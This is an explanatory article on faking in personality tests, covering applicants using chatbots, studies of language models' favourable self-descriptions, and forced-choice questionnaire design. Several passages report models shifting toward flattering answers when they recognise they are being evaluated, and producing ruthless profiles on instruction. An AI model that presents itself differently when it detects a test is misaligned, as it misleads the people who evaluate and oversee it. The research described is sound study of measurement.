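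To raise scores, a chatbot also has to fake better than applicants would on their own. Applicants willing to cheat with a chatbot are probably willing to exaggerate without one. Suppose an applicant with an honest score of 50 would have faked a 57, and the chatbot gets a 60. The score is 10 points too high, but the chatbot added only 3 of them. If people fake about as well as ChatGPT, as the experiments by Robie and colleagues suggest, even heavy chatbot use might hardly change the average score.

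A few successful fakers can change who gets hired while barely moving the average score. If 5 per cent of applicants use a chatbot and each gains a full standard deviation, the average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations. But if the employer hires the top tenth by score, those applicants will get about 18 per cent of the jobs. The change would be clearer among high scores than in the average, because the share of applicants above the old cutoff for the top 1 per cent would rise to about 1.4 per cent.

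The result may also soon be out of date. If the 27 months run from the release of ChatGPT, they end around February 2025. Since then, AI agents, which can carry out tasks on websites by themselves, have made copying less of a barrier. With an agent that reads each item and clicks on an answer, applicants wouldn't have the tedious job of copying items one at a time. Hogrefe says the effect of agents on assessments still needs study.

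### Newer models and an unpleasant job

No published study seems to have repeated these comparisons between people and chatbots with models from 2026. The closest is *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models but had no human sample. The models included Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, along with older ones such as Llama 3.3. The researchers measured the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy.

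The researchers used TRAIT, a test designed for language models, with about 1,000 items per trait. Each item describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it. A model's score is the percentage of items on which it picks a high-trait response.

In one condition, the models had to project "a ruthless strategic profile" for a senior post that would involve making decisions that hurt employees. Scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models, and psychopathy scores also rose a great deal in several. Popa and colleagues call this faking bad, but a candidate who comes across as ruthless to an employer looking for ruthlessness is faking in the ordinary sense. The models could therefore do more than make themselves sound pleasant. However, the prompt included the desired profile,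 so they didn't have to work out what the employer was looking for.

In another condition, the model had to appear seriously impaired in a court's psychological evaluation. Scores rose less than in the job condition, which the researchers attribute to the models' sensitivity to context. A simpler explanation is that manipulative or narcissistic answers don't help someone appear severely impaired, so a good faker would have little reason to give them.

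Some models didn't answer every item. Under the explicit instructions, between 37 and 61 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered out, mainly in the court condition, though the answers it did give showed some of the largest increases. A score based only on answered items can overstate how well a model fakes. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 items and picks a high response on 360 of them, it scores 90 per cent on the items it answered, but it gave a high response on only 36 per cent of the whole test.

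### Being able to fake and tending to fake

As with people, instructed faking shows a model's capability to fake but is weak evidence of its tendency to do so unasked. Suppose two models both score 4.9 out of 5 on agreeableness when told to impress, but without the instruction one scores 3.0 and the other 4.6. They are equally capable of producing a flattering profile, but the second produces one by default. A researcher who looked only at how much the instruction raised each score might conclude that the first model fakes more.

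The 4.6 also doesn't show that the second model is distorting its answers, since the model may really treat people more kindly. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model an invented character with known traits. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does this, with prompts that ask the character either to be honest or to make a good impression. But this method measures how well the model fakes for the character.

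The main part of Popa and colleagues' work came closer to measuring a tendency, because the prompts didn't tell the models how to present themselves. One prompt said the answers would help decide whether the model was suitable for a job at a psychological treatment centre. The baseline prompt said the answers were private and nobody would judge them. Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when a job was at stake, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy. When the prompt described the job that involved hurting employees, most Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose, but by much less than under the explicit instruction.

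The size of these shifts is easy to misjudge. The researchers express their direction with an index from −1 to +1, based only on the items where a model's answer changed. It works out as

Q = (changes to high − changes to low) / (all changes + 1)

If 100 answers change from high to low and 20 change the other way, Q is −80 / 121 = −0.66, and the score falls by 8 percentage points. If only nine answers change to low and one to high, Q is −8 / 11 = −0.73, although the score falls by less than one point. A value close to −1 shows that most changes went in the same direction, but there may have been few of them. This matters most for psychopathy, where several models already scored near zero and had little room to go lower.

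The shifts show that a model can adjust its answers to a situation without being told to fake. In people, we would put such a change down to wanting the job. But a prompt that begins by telling a model it is in a selection process also gives it a role, and the model may answer the way a job applicant probably would, just as it would continue a story about one. The promise of privacy in the baseline prompt sets a scene too, so the difference between the two scores is a difference between two roles.

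## Is a model that describes itself favourably faking?

Recent language models describe themselves favourably even when nobody tells them to impress. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 took the Big Five Inventory 20 times. On average, it scored 1.6 human standard deviations above the human mean on conscientiousness, 1.1 above on openness, 0.8 above on agreeableness and 1.1 below on neuroticism. Only its extraversion was close to the human mean. A recruiter might well suspect an applicant with these scores of faking, but it is less clear that the word fits a model.

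### What the word presupposes

Calling an applicant a faker assumes that the applicant has some level of the trait regardless of the test result, could have answered honestly, and had a reason not to. Suppose a man who is late for most appointments tells an employer that he is always punctual. His colleagues could confirm that he is usually late, he knows it himself, and he wants the job.

*Personality testing of large language models* cites a definition of personality as a relatively stable internal characteristic that we infer from someone's behaviours, attitudes, feelings and habits. A model may have no feelings, but it does have patterns of behaviour, such as how often it gives in when a user insists on something false. Such a pattern can serve as a trait level if it stays much the same from one conversation to the next, which may be true of only some behaviours.

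An honest answer also requires information about one's own behaviour. Someone who denies snoring because they have never heard it isn't lying. A model that rates itself as patient but is curt with users could be in the same position. Its pretraining data may contain a lot about patience and chatbots, but they can't contain reports on how this version behaves, because it didn't exist yet.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. A model has no career, and although post-training rewarded replies that people liked, that doesn't mean the model now aims to please. It may describe itself favourably out of habit, as a shop assistant says "fine, thanks" all day without trying to deceive anyone. To argue for a motive, a researcher would at least have to show that a model's answers depend on who is judging it or what is at stake. Popa and colleagues' job prompts had such an effect, though role-playing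 could also explain it.

### One statement at a time, or twenty together

Much of the debate goes back to *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024). They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, varying the number of statements per prompt from 1 to 20 and starting a new conversation for each batch. A model can tell little about the test from one statement, but its purpose is obvious from twenty.

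| GPT-4's average score (1 to 5) | 1 statement per prompt | 20 statements per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change of 1.20 standard deviations is more than twice what applicants typically add to their conscientiousness scores. Every model's scores shifted in the favourable direction. When the number of statements per prompt went from 1 to 10, the change was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

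Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising that they are being evaluated. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality test more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test shifted its answers to single statements about as much as showing it five statements at once. Paraphrasing the statements or shuffling their order made little difference. But recognition and bias are only loosely linked. GPT-3.5 recognised the test only 45 per cent of the time, yet its shift of 0.48 lies between those of the two Claude 3 models (0.29 and 0.62).

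The researchers also checked whether the models had simply become more inclined to agree. The questionnaire mixes ordinary and reversed statements, so more agreement would have pulled GPT-4's scores towards the middle, but they moved away from it. In another test, Salecha and colleagues reversed every statement, so more agreement would have made GPT-4 look less conscientious and less agreeable. Its scores still shifted in the favourable direction, by 0.37 points on average, compared with 0.76 when no statements were reversed.

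A tendency to agree doesn't easily explain why reversing the statements halved the shift, either. If that were the cause, the original mixed questionnaire should have produced a shift between 0.37 and 0.76, but it produced about 0.8. The reversed statements contained negations, which language models handle unreliably, and this may have made the answers noisier.

The experiment shows that the answers depend on how much of the test is visible, but not which answers are honest. With one statement per prompt, four of GPT-4's five averages were within about 0.3 points of 3, the middle of the scale. That could be a candid self-assessment, but a model with no basis for an answer would get the same scores by choosing the neutral option. When more of the test was visible, GPT-4 may therefore have started describing itself favourably, rather than replacing an honest description with a flattering one.

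The title of Stanford HAI's description of the study, *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, implies a motive that nobody had measured. Two of the researchers, Eichstaedt and Salecha, were a little more careful in PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, saying that models "try" to appear more likable, with the verb in quotation marks.

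*Beyond BFI* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their Big Five scores changed substantially with the number of questions per prompt and with whether the prompt included the earlier dialogue. The paper treats this as evidence that the questionnaire is unreliable for models. Unreliability is a problem, but by itself it would move scores in both directions, so it doesn't explain why the shifts that Salecha and colleagues found were favourable.

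### Four explanations of a favourable profile

A model may describe itself favourably for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply to the same model. It may recognise that it is being evaluated and present itself well, which is the only one of the four that resembles faking. Post-training may have given it an agreeable character that it reports accurately. It may tend to agree with any statement it is given. Or it may imitate a familiar profile, such as the typical results in published studies. Han and colleagues raise this last explanation as a possible consequence of contamination.

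| Explanation | Twenty statements instead of one | Reversed statements | Before post-training | Behaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | More favourable | Still favourable | Weaker, if post-training teaches it | Less favourable than the answers |
| Agreeable character, accurately reported | No change | Still favourable | Weaker | As favourable as the answers |
| Habit of agreeing | No change | Less favourable | Could go either way | Unrelated to the answers |
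| Familiar profile | More favourable, if the model has to recognise the test | Still favourable | Already present | Unrelated to the answers |

Models do have a habit of agreeing with test statements. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models answer reversed statements differently from people. *ActTraitBench* (2026) describes the problem as agreement with conflicting statements and warns that it can make the usual reliability statistics misleading.

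The most extensive evidence on this comes from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which compares 56 models with human respondents. It calculates each trait score twice, once from the ordinary statements and once from the reversed ones. If T is the trait level, b the bias towards agreeing and p the share of reversed statements, then

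score = T + b × (1 − 2p)

If a model scores 0.80 on the ordinary statements (p = 0) and 0.50 on the reversed ones (p = 1), on a scale from 0 to 1, then T is 0.65 and b is 0.15. The bias cancels out if the test has equal numbers of each kind of statement.

The Big Five Inventory isn't fully balanced. Only two of its ten openness statements are reversed, so a bias of 0.15 towards agreeing would add 0.09 to the score, or 0.36 points on the five-point scale. That is about half of GPT-5's lead over people on openness. But only three of the eight neuroticism statements are reversed, so the same bias would make a model look slightly more neurotic, whereas GPT-5 scored almost a full point lower than people. A habit of agreeing could therefore inflate parts of the favourable profile but can't produce all of it.

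*Apparent Psychological Profiles* concludes more broadly that response bias, rather than any underlying trait, accounts for the apparent consistency of models' answers. Negation doesn't seem to be the reason, since leaving out the reversed statements that contained it changed the correlations between the two kinds of score by at most 0.08. This conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to rank models by their scores. It doesn't refute Salecha and colleagues, because a bias that stays the same in both conditions cancels out when a model is compared with itself.

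Comparing models before and after post-training helps test the fourth explanation, because a profile merely imitated from pretraining data should already be there beforehand. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. (This is not the Han who studied contamination.) The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, with no statistically significant difference in extraversion or conscientiousness.

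The paper reports a gap in openness of about 1.5 standard deviations, but that figure is a logistic regression coefficient, which doesn't measure a difference between averages, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Pretrained models are also worse at following questionnaire instructions, and erratic answers tend to average out near the middle. Some of the change may therefore come from post-trained models answering more steadily.

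Still, the result fits Salecha's view, in *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, that the bias comes from the last stage of training, when people choose the replies they prefer. The result doesn't show whether the models' behaviour changed too.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how much a model's ratings depend on recognising the trait being measured. They rewrote questionnaire statements to make the trait less obvious, so that "is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured how much of the variation in a model's ratings was explained by the trait each statement belonged to. On the Big Five Inventory, this share fell in all eight models, from an average of 0.49 to 0.24.

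If a stable character lay behind the answers, rewording shouldn't matter so much. But the new statements are also more specific, so people's answers could become less consistent too. A talkative person, for example, might agree with the original and hesitate over the rewritten version. Song and colleagues also compared four pairs of pretrained and post-trained models on a values questionnaire. In all four pairs, post-training tied the answers more closely to the intended values, but only with the original wording. They found no consistent pattern of this kind on the Big Five Inventory.

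### Checking the answers against behaviour

The second explanation, that the model has an agreeable character and describes it accurately, can only be tested by looking at what models do. Behaviour serves the same purpose here as job performance does in studies of applicants, and it is much easier to collect. A researcher can give every model the same tasks hundreds of times, and the sample still includes the low scorers, whom an employer would have rejected. But the tasks have to match what the test statements describe, because an applicant can honestly call themselves conscientious and still be bad at the job.

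Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models psychological tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Giving the models an agreeable persona clearly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly affected their sycophancy.

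This tests whether traits and behaviour are connected in models as they are in people, which is not quite the same as testing whether models describe themselves accurately. Agreeable people tend to conform more, so a model that is kind to users but sticks to its opinion would count as a mismatch, even if it rated its own kindness correctly.

In people, too, broad traits predict specific actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20, whereas intentions towards a specific behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), the same group therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact behaviour in each task. The models answered either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

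| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five predicted none of these behaviours, even within one conversation. For sycophancy, where the link between self-report and behaviour collapsed, the models described their intentions similarly in both settings, but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questionnaire had apparently acted as a prompt and changed what the models did next. A researcher who gives the questionnaire and the behavioural test in one conversation could mistake this effect for an accurate self-report.

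For stereotypes, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more biased answers. These negative correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings, so they don't show that any model claims to be less biased than it is.

Song and colleagues measured behaviour closer to everyday use. They took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked some of the replies to particular traits and values by asking 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. Song's team computed the probability each model gave each reply. A model scored high on agreeableness if it favoured replies typical of agreeable people.

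They ranked the five traits within each model, once from its questionnaire answers and once from its replies. The rankings from the 44-item Big Five Inventory and its 10-item version correlated at 0.77 on average, but their correlations with the rankings from replies were only 0.26 and 0.11, respectively. A ranking of five traits is coarse, but the ten values gave a similar result, at about 0.3. People's questionnaire profiles did help to predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods are at least somewhat related. The comparison between people and models is imperfect because the people rated finished replies, while the model scores come from the probability of producing them.

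Questionnaires written for people might still fail with language models because they describe human habits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them on five tendencies.

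The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but that interval also included zero. For caution, which the raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more cautious than average.

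An average of 0.09 isn't far below the 0.12 to 0.14 found for personality tests among job applicants, but those tests were used to predict job performance, which depends on much besides personality. Contreras's raters judged the same tendencies that the items described. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also compared self-descriptions with closely matched behaviour, by turning questionnaire statements into scenarios. Across 25 models and four traits, the self-descriptions often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios.

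Language models are a risky substitute for the human raters. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by other models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras calls this finding suggestive because it comes from just 25 models and one uncorrected test.

These correlations show that the answers are a poor guide to how models differ, which counts against the second explanation. They don't show whether models describe themselves as better than they are, because raising every model's score by the same amount would leave a correlation unchanged, as it does with applicants. The best evidence on exaggeration comes from the pairs that Song and colleagues compared before and after post-training. Questionnaire scores for socially valued traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding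 scores from replies rose in only 7. Post-training seems to have improved the self-descriptions more consistently than the behaviour.

The case for the questionnaires rests mainly on *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; the 2025 journal version covers 18 models). The researchers argue that the scores can be reliable and valid, especially in larger post-trained models, and they found that the scores correlated with how models performed on text-writing tasks. They also used prompts to shape the models' personalities. If the same personality prompt precedes both the questionnaire and the writing task, a correlation shows that the model plays the part consistently, but not that it describes itself accurately without the prompt.

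In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks. He doesn't claim that a model is faking when it describes itself favourably.

### Is there a true score to distort?

Some researchers doubt that a model has a personality to misreport. Sühr and colleagues found that models' answers don't separate into five independent factors as people's do, and they call a language model's personality a potentially ill-defined concept. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, point out that psychologists validate a test by studying how individuals differ, and that it isn't clear a model counts as an individual. If these doubts are right, the T in the equation X = T + D + e doesn't exist for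 a model, so D can't be a departure from it.

Others think that researchers can measure the scores without settling this. Serapio-García and colleagues argue that the five factors needn't appear if the scores are reliable and predict behaviour. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* treats scores as response tendencies under standard prompts and makes no claim about inner dispositions. It defines socially desirable responding as the change in scores between an instruction to be honest and an instruction to impress. A researcher can compute that change whether or not the model has a true score. But "honest" is only a label for one of the prompts, and the model's answers to that prompt may not be accurate.

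The sceptics have the stronger case about broad traits, but some behaviour is stable enough for a self-description to be right or wrong about it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' bias scores in one conversation correlated 0.98 with those in another. The correlation was 0.45 for honesty about confidence and about zero for sycophancy. So a model could misreport its biases in a meaningful sense, but the question "how sycophantic are you?" may have no answer that holds from one conversation to the next.

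There is much less evidence that models could have given a more accurate answer. Only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-description and behaviour across separate conversations. A habit from post-training would also explain the favourable answers just as well as a motive would, so nobody has shown that the models are faking. The safer conclusion is that models' favourable self-descriptions are a poor guide to their behaviour.

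The case for faking would be much stronger if a model described itself accurately until it recognised the test. Suppose that raters judged GPT-4's conscientiousness in ordinary tasks to be about 3.25, the score it gave itself when shown one statement at a time, rather than 4.20, its score when shown twenty at once. GPT-4 would then have been able to describe itself accurately but have given a more flattering answer when shown twenty statements.

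The rewritten statements of Song and colleagues come closest to such a test. They made the trait harder to recognise, and questionnaire scores moved closer to the scores from replies, as one would expect if recognition distorts the answers. But the rewritten statements were also more concrete, and Kocielnik and colleagues got better predictions from concrete questions even though it was obvious what they measured. To separate the two effects, a researcher could write pairs of equally concrete statements, name the trait in only one of each pair, and see which answers match the model's behaviour.

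## How do forced-choice questionnaires work, and do they stop people from faking?

Forced-choice questionnaires make respondents choose between statements that look equally attractive, so they can't rate themselves highly on everything. This reduces faking but doesn't stop it. In studies that compared forced-choice tests with matching tests that present statements one at a time, forced choice reduced average score inflation by a little under half, and by slightly less on the traits that the situation rewarded.

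### Choosing between two virtues

Of the statements invented earlier, "I lay out my clothes the night before" counts towards conscientiousness and "I thank the bus driver" counts towards agreeableness. On a single-stimulus questionnaire, a faker can rate both 5 and raise both scores. On a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent sees the two statements side by side and chooses the one that describes them better. Choosing the first raises the conscientiousness score but gives up the chance to look agreeable. If both statements look equally good to an employer, the faker gains nothing by preferring either and may as well answer honestly.

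Frick points out, though, that instead of answering honestly, fakers may choose at random or look harder for small differences in how good the statements sound.

A forced-choice questionnaire shows statements in groups called blocks. Respondents pick one statement, mark the ones most and least like them, or rank them all. Ranking n statements gives n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a block of three gives 3 and a block of five gives 10. In *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider three to five statements per block reasonable, since five is about as many as people can hold in mind.

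### Why the old scores can't compare people

Suppose a questionnaire has four blocks, each with one statement about conscientiousness, one about agreeableness and one about extraversion. Traditional scoring gives 2 points to the statement a respondent ranks highest, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Each block is worth 3 points, so everyone's three trait scores add up to 12.

Anna is high on all three traits and Ben is low on all three, but both are most conscientious and least extraverted, so they rank the statements in the same order in every block. Carla is equally high on all three traits, so her points are spread evenly across them.

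| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's honest ratings (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| Ben's honest ratings | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Carla's honest ratings | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Anna's forced-choice points | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben's forced-choice points | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Carla's forced-choice points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Scores like these, which divide a fixed total among the traits, are called ipsative. They correctly show that Ben is more conscientious than he is extraverted. But an employer who used them to find the most conscientious applicant would rank Ben level with Anna and well above Carla, who is the most conscientious of the three.

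The fixed total also distorts the statistics. If k traits have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their total is

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²

Since everyone has the same total, the variance of the total must be zero, so the average correlation between trait scores is r = −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of traits. That is −0.50 on a test of three traits and −0.25 on a test of five, even if the traits are positively correlated in real people. The fixed total also distorts predictions of job performance. If conscientiousness scores rise with performance, some other trait's scores have to fall with it, even if that trait doesn't make people worse at the job.

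On some forced-choice tests, the total score can differ between people. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, call these tests quasi-ipsative. The Gordon inventory that the hotel and casino candidates took is an example. One way to let the total vary is to include statements that describe the low end of a trait. Suppose the choice is between "I lay out my clothes the night before" and "I forget to thank the bus driver". Someone who chooses the first statement earns a point for conscientiousness and another for agreeableness, because they rejected the rude statement. Someone who chooses the second earns nothing. The total then gives some information about the person's overall level, but it is also obvious which answer looks better.

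### The Thurstonian model

Many modern tests use a statistical model to work out comparable scores from people's choices. It builds on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment from 1927, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares adapted for forced-choice questionnaires in 2011. The Thurstonian model assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, a hidden value for how well it describes them, and that they choose the statement with the higher utility. Frick writes the utility as

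t = μ + λη + ε

Here η is the person's level on the trait. The loading λ shows how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and is negative if the statement describes the low end. The intercept μ reflects how readily people in general claim the statement, and ε is random error with variance ψ². The probability that someone prefers statement A to statement B is then

P(A over B) = Φ[(μA − μB + λAηA − λBηB) / √(ψA² + ψB²)]

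where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it.

To see what this achieves, suppose Anna is now one standard deviation above average on both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and Ben is one below average on both. Statement A is about conscientiousness and statement B is about agreeableness. The two statements have equal intercepts, and each has an error variance of 1 − λ².

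| Loadings of A and B | Probability that Anna picks A | Probability that Ben picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 97% | 3% |

With equal loadings, only the difference between a person's two traits matters, so the pair doesn't distinguish Anna from Ben. Unequal loadings help a little. A pair with one positive and one negative loading separates them almost completely, because Anna is very likely to choose the statement about a virtue and Ben the one about a fault. Including such pairs is called mixed keying.

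The test developer first estimates the loadings and intercepts from many people's answers. A computer then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's whole pattern of choices. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* also applies the model to language models' answers.

The Thurstonian model solves the comparison problem in theory, but it hasn't consistently made tests better at predicting performance. Martínez and Salgado cite a 2013 study by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares in which model-based scores had slightly higher validity than simple points. They also cite two later studies of quasi-ipsative tests in which simple points predicted better. Simple points are less of a problem on these tests than in the example of Anna, Ben and Carla because the total can differ from person to person.

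### Matching statements for desirability

To make the statements in a block equally attractive, developers usually ask people to rate how desirable each statement is and then put statements with similar ratings together. For the questionnaire Frick analysed, 33 psychology students rated the statements from 1 to 5. Developers can also ask people to answer as an ideal applicant would and see which statements they endorse.

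Matching statements for desirability conflicts with mixed keying. A scorer learns most about a person's trait level from pairs that combine a virtue with a fault, but any applicant can see which one to choose. Well-matched blocks mostly combine virtues with virtues or faults with faults, which makes trait levels harder to estimate.

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by building four forced-choice versions of a 60-statement questionnaire, each with the statements arranged in 20 blocks of three. The questionnaire measures six traits, the Big Five in a slightly different form plus honesty-humility. Online participants answered one version honestly, rated the same 60 statements one at a time, and reported things that personality might predict, such as their wages and conduct at work. Three months later, 1,177 of them took the personality tests again. This time they wrote down their dream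 job and imagined that getting an interview for it depended on the test.

| Version | Blocks with mixed keying | Average desirability gap within a block | Score inflation (d) | Variation in outside measures explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 20 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 6 of 20 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 12 of 20 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | 18.1% |

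The best-matched version was the hardest to fake, and the worst-matched version was easier to fake than ordinary ratings. Li and colleagues suggest that an attractive statement stands out more next to an unattractive one. A forced-choice test can therefore make faking easier if its developer matches the statements poorly.

Version 1 resisted faking, but when people answered honestly, it agreed less well with the ratings than the other versions did and explained the least variation in the outside measures. The last column somewhat overstates how well the ratings did, because many of the outside measures were themselves rating scales, and people who tend to give high ratings may do so on both. For facts such as education and wages, the ratings explained 8.5 per cent of the variation, and the forced-choice versions explained 7.2 to 9.9 per cent.

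Versions 2 and 3 resisted faking about equally well, although version 3 had more than twice as many mixed blocks. Li and colleagues recommend mixed keying in no more than about 30 per cent of blocks. When a block has to combine attractive and unattractive statements, they recommend pairing moderately attractive ones with moderately unattractive ones.

### Equally attractive for which job?

Two statements that look equally good in general may not look equally good for a particular job. Frick cites a 2005 experiment by Pauls and Crost in which participants described themselves as more agreeable when pretending to apply for a job as a nurse than as a manager. Suppose that raters give "I lay out my clothes the night before" and "I thank the bus driver" a 4.0 each for general desirability. For a job in a care home, the same raters might give the first statement 3.9 and the second 4.6. An applicant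 who thinks about the job can then see which statement to choose, even though the developer correctly matched the pair on general desirability.

An experiment by Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, shows how fakers use differences in desirability between paired statements. The 652 participants were online workers, nearly all of them employed. Some rated statements one at a time, while others took an adaptive forced-choice test with 100 pairs. For some of the forced-choice group, paired statements could differ by up to 0.20 on a desirability scale from 0 to 1, and for the rest by up to 0.10.

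When the researchers told participants to answer as an ideal employee would, scores rose by an average of 0.81 on the ratings, 0.28 on the loosely matched forced-choice test and 0.27 on the strictly matched one. Forced choice removed about two thirds of the average inflation, but the stricter matching added almost nothing. Its effect varied widely between traits.

| Trait | Rise on ratings (d) | Rise on strictly matched forced choice (d) |
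|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Structure (orderliness) | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Cooperativeness | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity (compassion) | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| Liveliness | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Assertiveness | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Drive and structure both belong to conscientiousness, and cooperativeness and sensitivity both belong to agreeableness. On the forced-choice test, participants seem to have accepted lower sensitivity scores to look more cooperative. A test that reported only agreeableness, as the average of cooperativeness and sensitivity, would have shown a modest rise of about 0.28 and hidden this trade-off.

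Huber and colleagues suggest using this behaviour against fakers by including attractive-sounding traits that don't count, so that applicants use some of their choices on them. This would work only while applicants didn't know which traits counted.

The experiment also included a group with a weaker incentive to fake. These participants could qualify for a draw for $10 bonuses if they had the traits employers want, but they were warned that false answers might disqualify them. Their scores were 0.13 higher than those of honest participants on the ratings, and 0.08 and 0.04 higher on the forced-choice tests. There was too little faking to show whether the forced-choice format reduced it. A real job is a stronger incentive than a small chance of $10, so this result is weak evidence about applicants.

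### Why 0.06 and 0.41 can both be right

Meta-analyses differ on how much faking remains in forced-choice tests. Cao and Drasgow found an overall inflation of 0.06, which suggests there is hardly any. However, Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, found an average inflation of 0.41 on forced-choice tests and 0.75 on rating tests. They included only studies that had matching tests in both formats, so differences between the tests or the people are unlikely to explain the gap between the formats.

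Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over traits, which also understated the gains that mattered at the hotels and casinos. Suppose that faking changes the Big Five scores as follows:

- conscientiousness: +0.6
- emotional stability: +0.4
- extraversion: 0.0
- openness: −0.3
- agreeableness: −0.4

The average change is 0.06, but the two traits most employers want have risen by half a standard deviation. Similarly, Cao and Drasgow found more inflation on traits highly relevant to the target job than on less relevant ones. Martínez and Salgado report that Cao and Drasgow's figure for conscientiousness was 0.23, nearly four times the overall average.

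Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.41 is also an overall figure. For the traits the situation rewarded, Speer and colleagues found 0.61 on forced-choice tests and 0.99 on ratings.

One very large study probably accounts for much of the rest. Martínez and Salgado say that more than 120,000 of the people in Cao and Drasgow's analysis took a US Army test. The group assumed to have answered honestly took the personality test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research. They may therefore have tried as hard to impress as the applicants they were compared with. If so, the small difference between the groups is weak evidence that the format prevents faking.

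A study of that size can swamp all the others. If 120,000 people show an inflation of 0.03 and 10,000 people in other studies show 0.40, weighting by sample size gives

(120,000 × 0.03 + 10,000 × 0.40) / 130,000 = 0.06

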